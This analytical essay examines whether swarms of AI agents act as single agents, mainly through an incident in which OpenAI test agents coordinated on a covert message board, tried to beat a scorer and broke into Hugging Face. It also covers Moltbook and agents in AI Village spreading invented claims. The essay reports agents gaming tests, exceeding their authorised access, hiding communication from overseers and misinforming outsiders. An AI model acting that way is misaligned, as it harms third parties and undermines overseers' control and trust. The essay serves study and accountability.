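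OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a less reassuring example of one agent influencing another. An agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems reasoned that it shouldn't, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Nobody could have predicted the first agent's decision to go ahead from its reasoning alone.

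Some agents risked their own tasks for what they called the "collective". One promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its chances, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. After another agent urged it to keep its word because the result would save hundreds, it decided to go ahead, although Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it ran the experiment. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag they had not earned and believed the scorer would fail them anyway. The agents that sent back information about the scorer are better evidence of concern for the group, since a malfunction could have made them fail their task and they gained nothing from success.

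Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the board's milestones alone. This is almost certain in the case of the scorer, because a lone agent would have stopped running before the answer arrived. They also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. As with the crash of 2010, the fact that a group did more than any member could alone is weak evidence that the group is an agent.

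### Evidence that there were many agents

No agent commanded the other 700. The successor was the most prominent organiser, but it sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July. It neither planned nor led the attack on Hugging Face, the group's largest undertaking. The founder had asked whether anyone had credentials for a restricted dataset there, a second agent found some, and others took over coordination once the attack was under way. The successor sent some assignments for the attack, hoping that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ExploitGym targets, and seemed to lose interest when its helpers found no connection. The group could still count as an agent, because a group agent does not need one member in command.

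The agents' shared motive is a more serious difficulty. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping their peers or the collective. Most of the agents therefore had their own reason to join.

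An observer could have learned the group's main aim, getting past the scorer, from almost any member's notes. This makes it a shared goal, like the spending target each purchasing agent might hold, rather than a collective one. But the board helped spread the goal. The founder told its successor about the supposed check, and other agents posted warnings about the check, so agents that had never read the ExploitGym paper could have picked up the same false belief.

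The rush to join can be described as one agent moving most of its effort to a promising lead, or as hundreds of agents with the same problem reading the same announcement. The second description better explains why nearly all of them moved. We might expect an organisation with several projects under way to keep more of its members on the others, whereas Riedl's number-guessing groups overshot in much this way when every member reacted alike to the same signal. Once they had joined, however, the agents specialised in different parts of the attack, which coordinators assigned to them.

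The agents also looked more coordinated than they were because they were copies of one model. Two of them apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Agents often understood terse messages that should have made little sense without context, perhaps because the senders were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The board's founder concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and were therefore a collective, apparently without realising that they had followed its example.

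Agents had used the software store as a message board in May and June. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, which erased the old messages, and began launching new runs the next day. Within a day, agents were communicating through the store again by a different method. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) described this as persistence by agents that "spun up a new version" of the board. But these agents were new runs that could not read the old messages, and the one that started the new board was looking for leaked code when it noticed that it could create folders. OpenAI also points out that it had trained the research model while the earlier board existed. Rebuilding the board would be a good example of the flexibility expected of a group agent if a single group had done it, but the copies probably brought the habit from training, which does not require a group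 that survived the wipe.

The agents often got in one another's way. The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts". One agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. Another protested that a rival's traffic was blocking its work and that the rival had "ignored our pause requests". After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A few agents looked at the board and refused to take part. OpenAI concluded that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", but many companies aren't perfectly coherent either. Friction of this kind makes predictions that treat the swarm as one agent less reliable, but it doesn't show that there was no group agent.

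At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many runs stopped at the same time, including those of leading coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them. GPT-5.6 Sol had identified eleven agents as the most important organisers of the attack, and all eleven were gone by early that day. Activity then fell sharply, but a company that lost most of its managers overnight would stall too, so the drop alone is weak evidence about whether the group was one agent or many. Like the purchasing team that stopped at $960, the group partly recovered. The attack never regained its former scale, perhaps partly because it had produced nothing useful about the scorer, but on 13 July a new coordinator was active, and the remaining agents had returned to an older target, the software store, and gained administrator access to it.

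The board as a whole was more than an aggregate, since assignments, vetoes and deadlines changed what its members did, but it was much looser than a single agent. Some projects within it came closer to being one, especially the project on the scorer, which kept the same aim as the agents working on it were replaced. Even there, an engineer could have found the aim in the successor's notes.

### How far the record can be trusted

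Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They could read only a small part themselves, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysts made mistakes that people missed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysts had lied, though they did not notice any lies.

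They also warn that the analysts may have exaggerated "the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities", which would make the group look more like one agent than it was. They searched every transcript for large joint projects and for team structures, the two searches most relevant to group agency, but did not have time to read much of the resulting analysis. They also did not check the classification of motives in detail, so the numbers of agents and messages are more reliable than the claims about why agents joined.

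OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. It does not seem to have held back many transcripts, since Wijk and colleagues took 100 messages at random and matched 99 of them to agents in their set. A more serious limitation is that they could not run the research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible. Nobody could therefore repeat the episode without the successor or with its messages blocked. Tests of group agency depend on interventions like these, and only the accidents of 6 and 12 July come close to them.

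### What OpenAI noticed at the time

OpenAI's staff had several chances to discover that supposedly separate runs were in contact.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or their tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The messaging continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
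| 5 July | After heavy traffic from agents crashed the store, responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the weakness and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving the store's credentials | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs that day and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next |

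None of these alerts came during the attack, which lasted from 10 to 13 July. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

The alert of 27 June, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) singled out, is the hardest to excuse, because the responders had identified the message board. They treated it as a hole in the store's security, fixed that and ran the tests again, like the engineers who delete the notes on a shared disk and restart the program. Yet OpenAI maintains that the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for the July response. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, points out that, according to the technical report, early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's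 shorter summary uses "should" instead of "could".

OpenAI has monitors that read chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests, and it does not describe anybody reviewing the runs individually as they happened. So this was not a case in which every agent passed its own inspection and only the group was dangerous. Individual review would probably have found a great deal. OpenAI later applied its automatic reviewer, which checks an agent's actions before they take effect, to some of the runs, and the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI also believes that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

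Reviewing each run would have exposed agents that were breaking the rules. Somebody would still have had to notice that they were working together, but could have done so by knowing that the runs were in contact, whether or not they formed a group agent. OpenAI now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between runs as a reason to escalate an incident.

### The dispute over description

The best-known retelling is Dwarkesh Patel's *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, which names individual agents after figures from ancient Macedonia and Rome. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) found the comparison to civilizations compelling because people could understand it, but observed that civilizations are best known for conquering. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that language like Patel's does harm, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic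 of AI companies, reprinted the argument on 31 August. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar agrees with Seth that Patel makes the agents sound too human, citing "giddy with excitement" and "sacrificed themselves", and would prefer the dry style of an air-crash investigation.

Patel's word "civilization" fits how the agents behaved but misleads about their motive. A civilization is usually a large number of people who share customs, pass on knowledge and quarrel, rather than a single agent, and the agents on the board did all of these things. But they attacked Hugging Face for clues about a test, and there is no sign that they wanted territory or power for its own sake. Haldar picks out two phrases, one about giddiness and the other "sacrificed themselves." One agent did write "OH MY GOD!" when it found the board, but that is no evidence of giddiness in a model trained on human writing.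 "Sacrificed themselves" is accurate if it means that agents knowingly gave up their chance of completing a task, but misleading if it suggests that they had lives to lose, or that they all gave up something they still expected to get.

*Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (Goedecke, 2026) takes the other side, arguing that we predict these systems better by treating them as human-like than as "stochastic parrots", programs that only reproduce patterns in text. Goedecke argues that the human-like description explains the self-sacrifice, the unrewarded help, the hierarchy of planners and workers, and the refusals, whereas treating the agents as ordinary programs requires a new theory for each. He does not claim that the agents are conscious. People say that Amazon wants something, or that a chess program is trying to protect its king, without supposing that either has feelings.

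Goedecke is right that describing the agents in terms of goals and beliefs is useful here. Someone who knew that they wanted to pass and believed a scorer would read their records could have made sense of days of otherwise baffling work. But people already knew most of the things on his list when they applied the description to them, and explaining what is already known is a weaker test than forecasting it. He also concedes that anyone who expects a parrot trained on human text to behave as humans do has in effect accepted his view. If so, the two sides may expect much the same behaviour and disagree mainly about what to call it.

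Describing the agents as human-like also gets some things wrong. Among seven hundred people who knew that they were attacking an innocent company, at least one would probably have told an outsider. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Some agents took their worries to the board instead. People in large groups also tend to let others do the work, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding among the agents. An observer who expected goal-directed agents that were unusually ready to help copies of themselves would have predicted their behavior better than one who expected them to act like people.

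Goedecke's argument does not show that there was one agent either. A crowd of human-like individuals can share information, follow leaders and make sacrifices without becoming a single agent. His comparison with Amazon would support that claim only if treating the board as one agent predicted more than treating its members as agents, and nobody has compared the two approaches.

Goedecke's main target is Eryk Salvaggio's essay *Models Don't Go Rogue*, from which he takes the image of the agents as "steel balls bouncing around". By his account, the essay ends by blaming OpenAI for not building in enough safeguards. Goedecke agrees that OpenAI is to blame but denies that this depends on the image, since OpenAI would also be responsible if a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face as part of a project. The record supports both men on OpenAI's responsibility, because OpenAI set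 impossible tasks, gave the agents a shared store and left its monitors off, whatever the agents were. The image fits the agents less well, since a steel ball can't respond to what a message means, and the agent that hesitated went ahead because of what GO meant under the board's rules.

Alexei Grinbaum distinguishes the order that emerged among the agents from the protagonist that reporters made out of it, two things that these arguments tend to conflate. The order is well documented. Writers create the protagonist when they attribute to the whole group a decision that appears nowhere in the record. Fortune wrote that the agents "appeared to decide on their own" that collaborating would get them to their goal faster. Individual agents did decide to ask for help or give it, but the founding agent was only looking for ideas about its own task, and the agents never collectively decided to form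 a group.

Technical writers can also describe many agents as a single protagonist. OpenAI says in its technical report that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". That is a fair summary if the objective was to get into Hugging Face. But most of the agents wanted to get in to learn how to beat the scorer, and by 13 July they had found no general way to do that. According to OpenAI, none of their work improved their scores.

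## How over-attribution leads to wrong predictions and misplaced trust

The way people describe a group of agents affects what they do about it. People who think the group is one agent will look for a plan, a motive and perhaps a leader, and may find something that resembles them even in a loosely organised group. On OpenAI's message board, the successor would have looked like the leader to remove, but it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. Removing it would have left the shared software store open, and hundreds of other agents would still have had the same reason to attack.

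### The supposed plot on Moltbook

In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a website modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work with its owner's files and messaging apps. Within days the site had posts about being conscious, manifestos against humanity and a religion called Crustafarianism. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* described one agent complaining that "the humans are screenshotting us" and others proposing a private language. Elon Musk called it the "very early stages of the singularity". *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) ran under a headline about agents that "plot to overthrow humans". It reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had first called the site incredible and later a "dumpster fire".

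If the agents had been plotting together, we would expect them to answer one another, build on earlier plans and carry on after an interruption. We would also expect them to have come up with the plot themselves, but people were involved in much of what appeared on Moltbook. The security company Wiz found that anyone could access the site's database, and its *Hacking Moltbook* reported that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents. Moltbook didn't limit how many agents a person could register, and one Wiz researcher told reporters that he had his own agent register a million. People could also post as agents without using any AI.

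In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to tell from post times alone which accounts ran by themselves and which had people prompting them. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, every four hours or more for Moltbook, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can prompt one at any time. Li measured unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap, so perfectly regular posting scores 0. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

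Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had attracted attention. Moltbook went offline for about two days at the start of February, and owners then had to reconnect their agents. Li therefore compared how common each theme was before and after the outage.

| Theme | Timing of the first account's posts | How far the theme fell after the shutdown | Li's explanation |
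|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 times | People started it |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 times | People started it |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5 times | People started it |
| Manifestos against humanity | Unclear | 7.2 times | People probably started it |
| Posts about "my human" | Not classified | 3.9 times | Moltbook's instructions to agents suggested it |
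| Secret language | Not classified | 1.6 times | Mixed evidence |

These results are less certain than the percentages suggest. The first account to post a manifesto scored 0.88, but an agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random a quarter of the time would score about 0.87 with nobody prompting it. The accounts Li calls autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, while an agent that posts once every four hours would post only six times, so many of them must have been on some other schedule. Li had no accounts of known type to check the method against, and 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify. The paper also contradicts itself on whether human-operated or automatic agents came back first after the shutdown. The themes may have faded partly because the novelty wore off.

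Other researchers are more cautious about separating people from agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days of Moltbook data, cannot determine whether a given agent is autonomous, human-directed or human-operated. But there is other evidence of human involvement. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. Even an agent that nobody prompts follows its owner's configuration files, which, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), specify its beliefs, personality and posting rules. The business professor Ethan Mollick told Huamani that the science fiction didn't surprise him, since models learn from Reddit posts and stories about AI.

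Moltbook's agents took little notice of each other, which is better evidence against a group agent than human involvement is, since companies consist of people and can still be group agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that the agents barely adapted to feedback or to one another, and that no account or shared idea stayed influential for long. Li found that only about 1% of commenting links were mutual, meaning that each agent had commented on the other's posts, compared with 20–30% of links in human social networks. The agents' descriptions of themselves were also a poor guide to what they did. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), 97.9% of them never posted in a community that matched the topic of their own profile.

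A moderator trying to stop a rebellion by banning its leaders would therefore have found no lasting leaders. Editing the instructions that Moltbook gave to every agent would probably have had more effect, at least on the posts about "my human", because those instructions invited agents to share something they had helped their human with. Posting limits would have curbed four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments Li collected, nearly all on one day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to a script, probably run by one person, although the comments were varied enough that there could have been several operators.

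The excited coverage of Moltbook arguably did some good, since the site's sudden fame drew Wiz to it. But Wiz found the open database by reading the website's code, and anyone studying the agents' manifestos for signs of a plot would have missed it. The database exposed private messages and the keys to every agent's account, so an outsider could have taken over any of them. That was a more immediate danger than anything the agents had written about overthrowing humans.

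### Agreement among many agents

People may also trust a group too much because they mistake it for a competent body, like a panel of experts. A good panel deserves more trust than any one member because its members bring different knowledge and catch one another's mistakes. Several agents that give the same answer can look like such a panel even if they are copies of one model, or if one answered and the others repeated it.

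Agreement among agents is much stronger evidence when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If five agents make independent mistakes and all say yes, there is a 99.9% chance that yes is right. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is only 80%. If they all copy one agent's answer on half the questions and judge the other half independently, their unanimous answers are right about 85% of the time.

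In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether several agents sway people more than one does. They analysed data from 93 people who discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. The arguments were the same whether one agent gave them all or three or five agents took turns.

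People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved about half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved slightly away. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted because five opponents felt like a threat to their freedom to choose. When the agents agreed with people, those with five agents became more extreme in their views than those with three, but not significantly more extreme than those with one.

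People reported feeling more pressure to agree with five agents than with one. One person in the one-agent group mentioned pressure in their written answers, as did four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One participant compared the agents to a high school clique. But people did not report relying more on the agents' opinions as information when there were more agents. Song and colleagues think this may be because people regard AI agents as products of the same system, so agreement among them seems like repetition.

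This is evidence against the idea that people naturally mistake agreement among agents for independent confirmation. The danger in this experiment was social pressure, which can change someone's mind without making the agents seem any more reliable. The result may not apply to factual questions. Someone who asks five agents whether a contract is valid might be more inclined to treat the number that agree as evidence than someone discussing video games. The groups of participants were also small, and those in the five-agent group were on average about seven years younger than the others. Within that group, younger people tended to report more pressure, so age may explain part of the difference.

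Counting copies as independent witnesses is a mistake, but it isn't over-attribution. Witnesses are useful because they are separate agents, and a user who thought of five copies as a single agent would give their agreement less weight. Users can also over-attribute agency by assuming that the group has checked its answer as a panel would. Calling five copies a "review board" encourages both mistakes.

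### The list of 93 people

Agents that talk to each other can agree for worse reasons than copies that never communicate. In AI Digest's AI Village, several agents, each with its own computer and memory, work towards a goal and talk in a group chat that visitors can join. In 2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3, an OpenAI model, invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create an empty file with "93" in its name.

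All four agents then spent four days looking for the missing contacts, although people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. The project's timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, includes an organiser's message explaining that one agent had probably made the list up and all of them had then recorded it in their memories. According to the timeline's summary, which was written by a language model and may contain errors, o3 reported digital fingerprints of files that weren't there.

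Asking the four agents separately would have shown that they all remembered the list. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but this was no protection because they all read the same chat. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains how such beliefs last. An agent can check a doubtful claim against its logs while it is still working, but after it has summarised its notes several times, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it.

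In a later project, false beliefs of this kind reached outsiders. Claude agents in the Village built a tool to help people find benefits they could claim, and emailed charities about it. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that only one charity, Heifer International, replied, and it turned them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". The agents exaggerated the claim as they repeated it, and Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, even though it had received its own rejection from the charity. A charity that heard this from two of the agents might have thought it had two sources, when both claims came from one misread rejection.

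A reader of those emails might also suspect that the agents were an organisation with a policy of lying. Tekofsky found no agent whose chain of thought expressed an intention to lie, so a search for whoever gave the order would probably have failed. Correcting Sonnet's message would have helped, but it wouldn't have been enough, because the agents later invented users and testimonials for a puzzle game without a misleading message from another agent. Some of their agreement therefore came from copying and some from habits the models shared. A user who wants a second opinion should ask what each agent checked, since one agent that opens a file and finds it empty provides better evidence than four that rely on their memory of its contents.

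### Descriptions that may come true

Language models learn from text about AI, so stories about AI groups that conspire against people could influence how later models behave. Experiments support part of this worry. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four small language models from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as making a successor model loyal to the current model instead of to the developers. Some scenarios matched the situations in the added text, and others did not.

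| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from the training data, the models made better choices, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. Adding more text about misaligned AI increased misaligned choices only slightly, and the effect did not extend to other scenarios. After further training to make the models helpful assistants, the model trained on the extra text made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The increase did persist in some versions where the researchers added the extra text only late in the initial training. All these scenarios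 involved a single assistant, so they give no direct evidence about groups.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) came closer to testing groups in *Social Priors*. They mainly studied how descriptions of human users affect a model, but for comparison they also trained one on the text about misaligned AI from Tice and colleagues. They then had five copies of a model share a simulated lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent chooses how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake fills up again. Copies of the original model kept the fishery going for a year in all five runs, but copies trained on misaligned-AI text emptied the lake in all 15 runs.

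Groups of a model trained to expect kindly human users also failed in nine of 15 runs. This type of training may therefore cause some of the failures whatever the text is about, so the earlier result doesn't prove that stories about bad AI produce bad groups. When Kumar and colleagues put one agent trained on misaligned-AI text among four originals, the fish lasted the year in five of 15 runs. That agent hardly ever planned to mislead the others and often described its own catch as cooperative. Emptying the lake is also a failure to act together, which agents would need to do well in order to conspire.

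Moltbook posts, including the manifestos, could end up in training data. When Brach and colleagues trained a model on Moltbook posts, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 37% to 19%. However, the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21%, so little of the harm seems to come from AI agents having written the posts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, because it shows that a model can absorb what a text says about AI without behaving accordingly. Training on invented documents convinced a model, judging by its answers, that exploiting flaws in its tasks was compatible with being well behaved, but the model still became more broadly misaligned when it learned to exploit them.

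None of these experiments varied how the training text described groups of AI systems. Such descriptions could in principle affect groups more than single models, because what an agent does often depends on what it expects the others to do. In the two-player game of Jørgensen and colleagues, option 1 is rewarded only if both players choose it. A model that has read many stories in which AI agents band together might expect its copies to do so and join in. If enough copies did this, they might become a group agent, and a description that was over-attribution at first would become correct. Riedl's number-guessing agents did coordinate better when they were instructed to think about one another, but a direct instruction is likely to have a much stronger effect than a story in the training data.

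Even if the worry is justified, it isn't a reason to stop writing about AI groups that act together. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding examples of good AI behavior worked much better than removing text about AI, and people need accurate accounts of incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The worry is a better reason to avoid inventing plots and to publish more about groups of agents that found a chance to cheat and reported it.

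### When agent language is a useful shorthand

Many people who say that a group of agents "wanted" something would say they mean it as shorthand that everyone understands, and often they are right. When AI Digest writes about the "collective memory" of the Village's agents, regular readers know that each agent keeps its own notes. But an engineer who took the phrase literally would expect to correct the false note about the 93 people in one place, when it was in four separate memories.

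One way to test a shorthand is to write out the longer version and see whether it would change what anyone expects or does. "Moltbook's agents have founded a religion" suggests a movement that will grow. The longer version, that one account announced a church and some others posted about it, leaves open whether anyone would keep it up. In Li's data, Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% of posts and comments to 0.18% after the shutdown. Similarly, "the agents confirmed the booking" is harmless if each agent checked it, but misleading if one checked and three repeated the answer.

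Sometimes a group's logs are too long to read, so nobody knows in detail what the group did. The claim "the group is trying to get more computing time" is then a prediction rather than a summary, and the people in charge can test it by blocking one source of computing time and seeing whether the group looks for another.

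## Whether treating a collective as an agent weakens human accountability

Describing a group of agents as acting on its own can be accurate and still do harm if it gives the people who ran the group an excuse. Two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) quoted the social scientist Hannes Cools, who thought such descriptions deflected some criticism from the company and pointed out that switching off safeguards is a human decision. In the same report, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said that as far as anyone could tell the system had done the hack "all by itself". Both can be right, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI decided to run them with reduced safeguards. An audience impressed by the agents' independence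 may forget that decision. Some companies may encourage this on purpose, but an honest description could have the same effect.

The worry rests on an argument with three premises:

1. People who see an agent behind a harm blame that agent.
2. The blame they give it is taken from the humans who built or ran it.
3. An AI collective cannot pay compensation, suffer punishment or reform as a person can.

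If all three claims are true, treating a collective as an agent moves blame to something that can't answer for it, and accountability is lost. But if people can blame a collective without blaming its developers any less, it matters much less that nobody can fine the collective.

### Blame for a bank hack

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people in Britain and the United States short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. They rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. In one experiment, about 160 people each read a story in which the AI had low, moderate or high autonomy. In a later experiment, another 160 read stories that divided the AI into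 a language model, which planned the theft, and a tool that carried it out.

| AI's autonomy | Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The user asked for money and told the AI to hack banks | 87 | 47 |
| Moderate | The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| High | The AI decided to seek power, and hacked banks to pay for it | 49 | 73 |
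| Low, AI in two parts | As for low autonomy | 93 | Model 48, tool 50 |
| Moderate, AI in two parts | As for moderate autonomy | 28 | Model 70, tool 79 |

People blame an AI system even when it only follows orders, but they hold it to a lower standard than a human. In Carro and Lagnado's study, a human who hacked banks on an AI's orders got a blame score of 87, while an AI that did so on a human's orders got 47.

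The user's score falls from 87 to 50 as the AI's autonomy rises from low to moderate. We would expect people to blame the user less even if no blame moved to the AI, because the user orders a theft in the first case and only asks for money in the second. The comparison between moderate and high autonomy is better evidence of whether autonomy shifts blame. At high autonomy the AI chooses the goal as well as the means, yet neither score changes by as much as one point.

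Another experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated the developer about 78 both for causing the losses and for deserving blame. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, mainly when the user had only asked for money, but hardly affected the AI's. So people who regarded the AI as a major cause still blamed the company behind it. Every version included the AI, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have blamed the developer more without it.

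Dividing the AI in two had the largest effect on the user who had asked only for money, whose blame fell from 50 to 28. The total blame for everyone in the story rose from 123 to 177, so participants weren't dividing a fixed amount, but having more parties to blame still seems to have helped the human. Insisting that a swarm is only a lot of separate programs may therefore be a poor way to protect accountability, because a list of separate programs might shield people from blame better than a single group agent would.

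This result calls for caution. Carro and Lagnado compared participants from two different experiments, whose average ages were 38 and 45. A language model and its tool are also very different from 700 agents on a message board, and the person who was blamed less was a user with an innocent request, not a company that had ignored warnings. Users who had ordered the theft were not blamed less. A more direct test would describe the same attack to everyone, call the attackers "a swarm" for half of them and "hundreds of agents" for the rest, and ask how much the developer was to blame.

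Some evidence supports the second premise. Carro and Lagnado cite Joo (2024), who found that people who perceive a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. Results in the other studies they review vary by setting. For instance, people blamed the system more than the human in cases about self-driving vehicles but judged the two about equally in health care.

### Group minds and their members

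In 2012, the psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young asked 24 people to rate the minds of 20 groups and their average members. The groups included McDonald's, the US Marine Corps and all Facebook users. The more of a mind people saw in a group, the less they saw in its average member (correlation −0.60). To test what causes this, Waytz and Young had 62 people read about student clubs. In one version, the drama club's members all came from Ypsilanti, Michigan, and lived in the same house. In another, they came from all over the world and lived all over the city.

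| What people rated | Close-knit clubs | Loose clubs |
|---|---|---|
| The club has a mind | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Its average member has a mind | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| The club is responsible for what it does | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Its average member is responsible for what the club does | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Its average member is responsible for their own actions | 5.9 | 6.0 |

Describing a club as close-knit made people see more of a mind in the club and less in its members. Even so, people held members of close-knit clubs more responsible for the club's actions than members of less close-knit clubs, and about equally responsible for their own actions.

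Waytz and Young's last experiment used videos of fish, which makes it closer to the case of an AI collective. The 25 participants watched fish of one size swimming together and fish of mixed sizes swimming separately. They again held the coordinated fish more responsible than the others for what their group did (4.2 against 2.7), but much less responsible for their own actions (2.8 against 5.4). Treating a group as one agent may therefore hide what individual members did. That would be a problem in investigating the Hugging Face attack, because an investigator needs to know which agents urged others on and which refused to take part.

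These experiments leave out developers, who matter most here and aren't members of the AI collectives they build. The results show that blame for a group and for its members can rise together, but not that blame for a group and for its developer would.

*The paradox of group mind* suggests that people see little mind in "a group of people" but more in "people in a group", because the second phrase draws attention to the individuals. If so, a reporter's choice between "a swarm of agents" and "agents in a swarm" could affect whom readers blame, but the evidence is preliminary.

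### Responsibility on top of responsibility

Blaming one party doesn't require blaming another less. List and Pettit hold that a group agent's responsibility is in addition to its members' responsibility. A court that fines a company for fraud can still convict the manager who planned it.

According to List, individuals share responsibility for what a group agent does if they carried out its actions knowingly and freely, authorised them, or designed the organisation. He applies the same test to AI systems, where the people in these roles include operators, owners, regulators and software designers. At OpenAI, staff launched the tests, on-call responders advised that a run using the message board did not have to stop, and others had trained the research model to collaborate. Classifying the board as a group agent would not change any of these facts.

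List does offer developers one possible excuse, comparing a system's designer to a parent, who is not normally responsible for what an adult child does. This might excuse a designer whose system left their control years ago, but OpenAI was running the agents itself, had set their tasks and could have stopped them. Andreas Matthias, whom List quotes, argued in 2004 that manufacturers cannot be responsible for learning machines whose behaviour they cannot predict. List denies that unpredictability alone excuses them. Someone who releases a bull into a crowded street can't predict whom it will hurt, but is still to blame.

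The law often holds one party liable for what another agent does. An employer may have to compensate people whom an employee harms at work, even though the employee can also be at fault. Goedecke's comparison with overenthusiastic interns relies on much the same idea. List reports a reviewer's suggestion that owners could be liable for their AI agents in this way, even if the agents have no grasp of morality. A company can therefore be liable for a harm even when another agent caused it.

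### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

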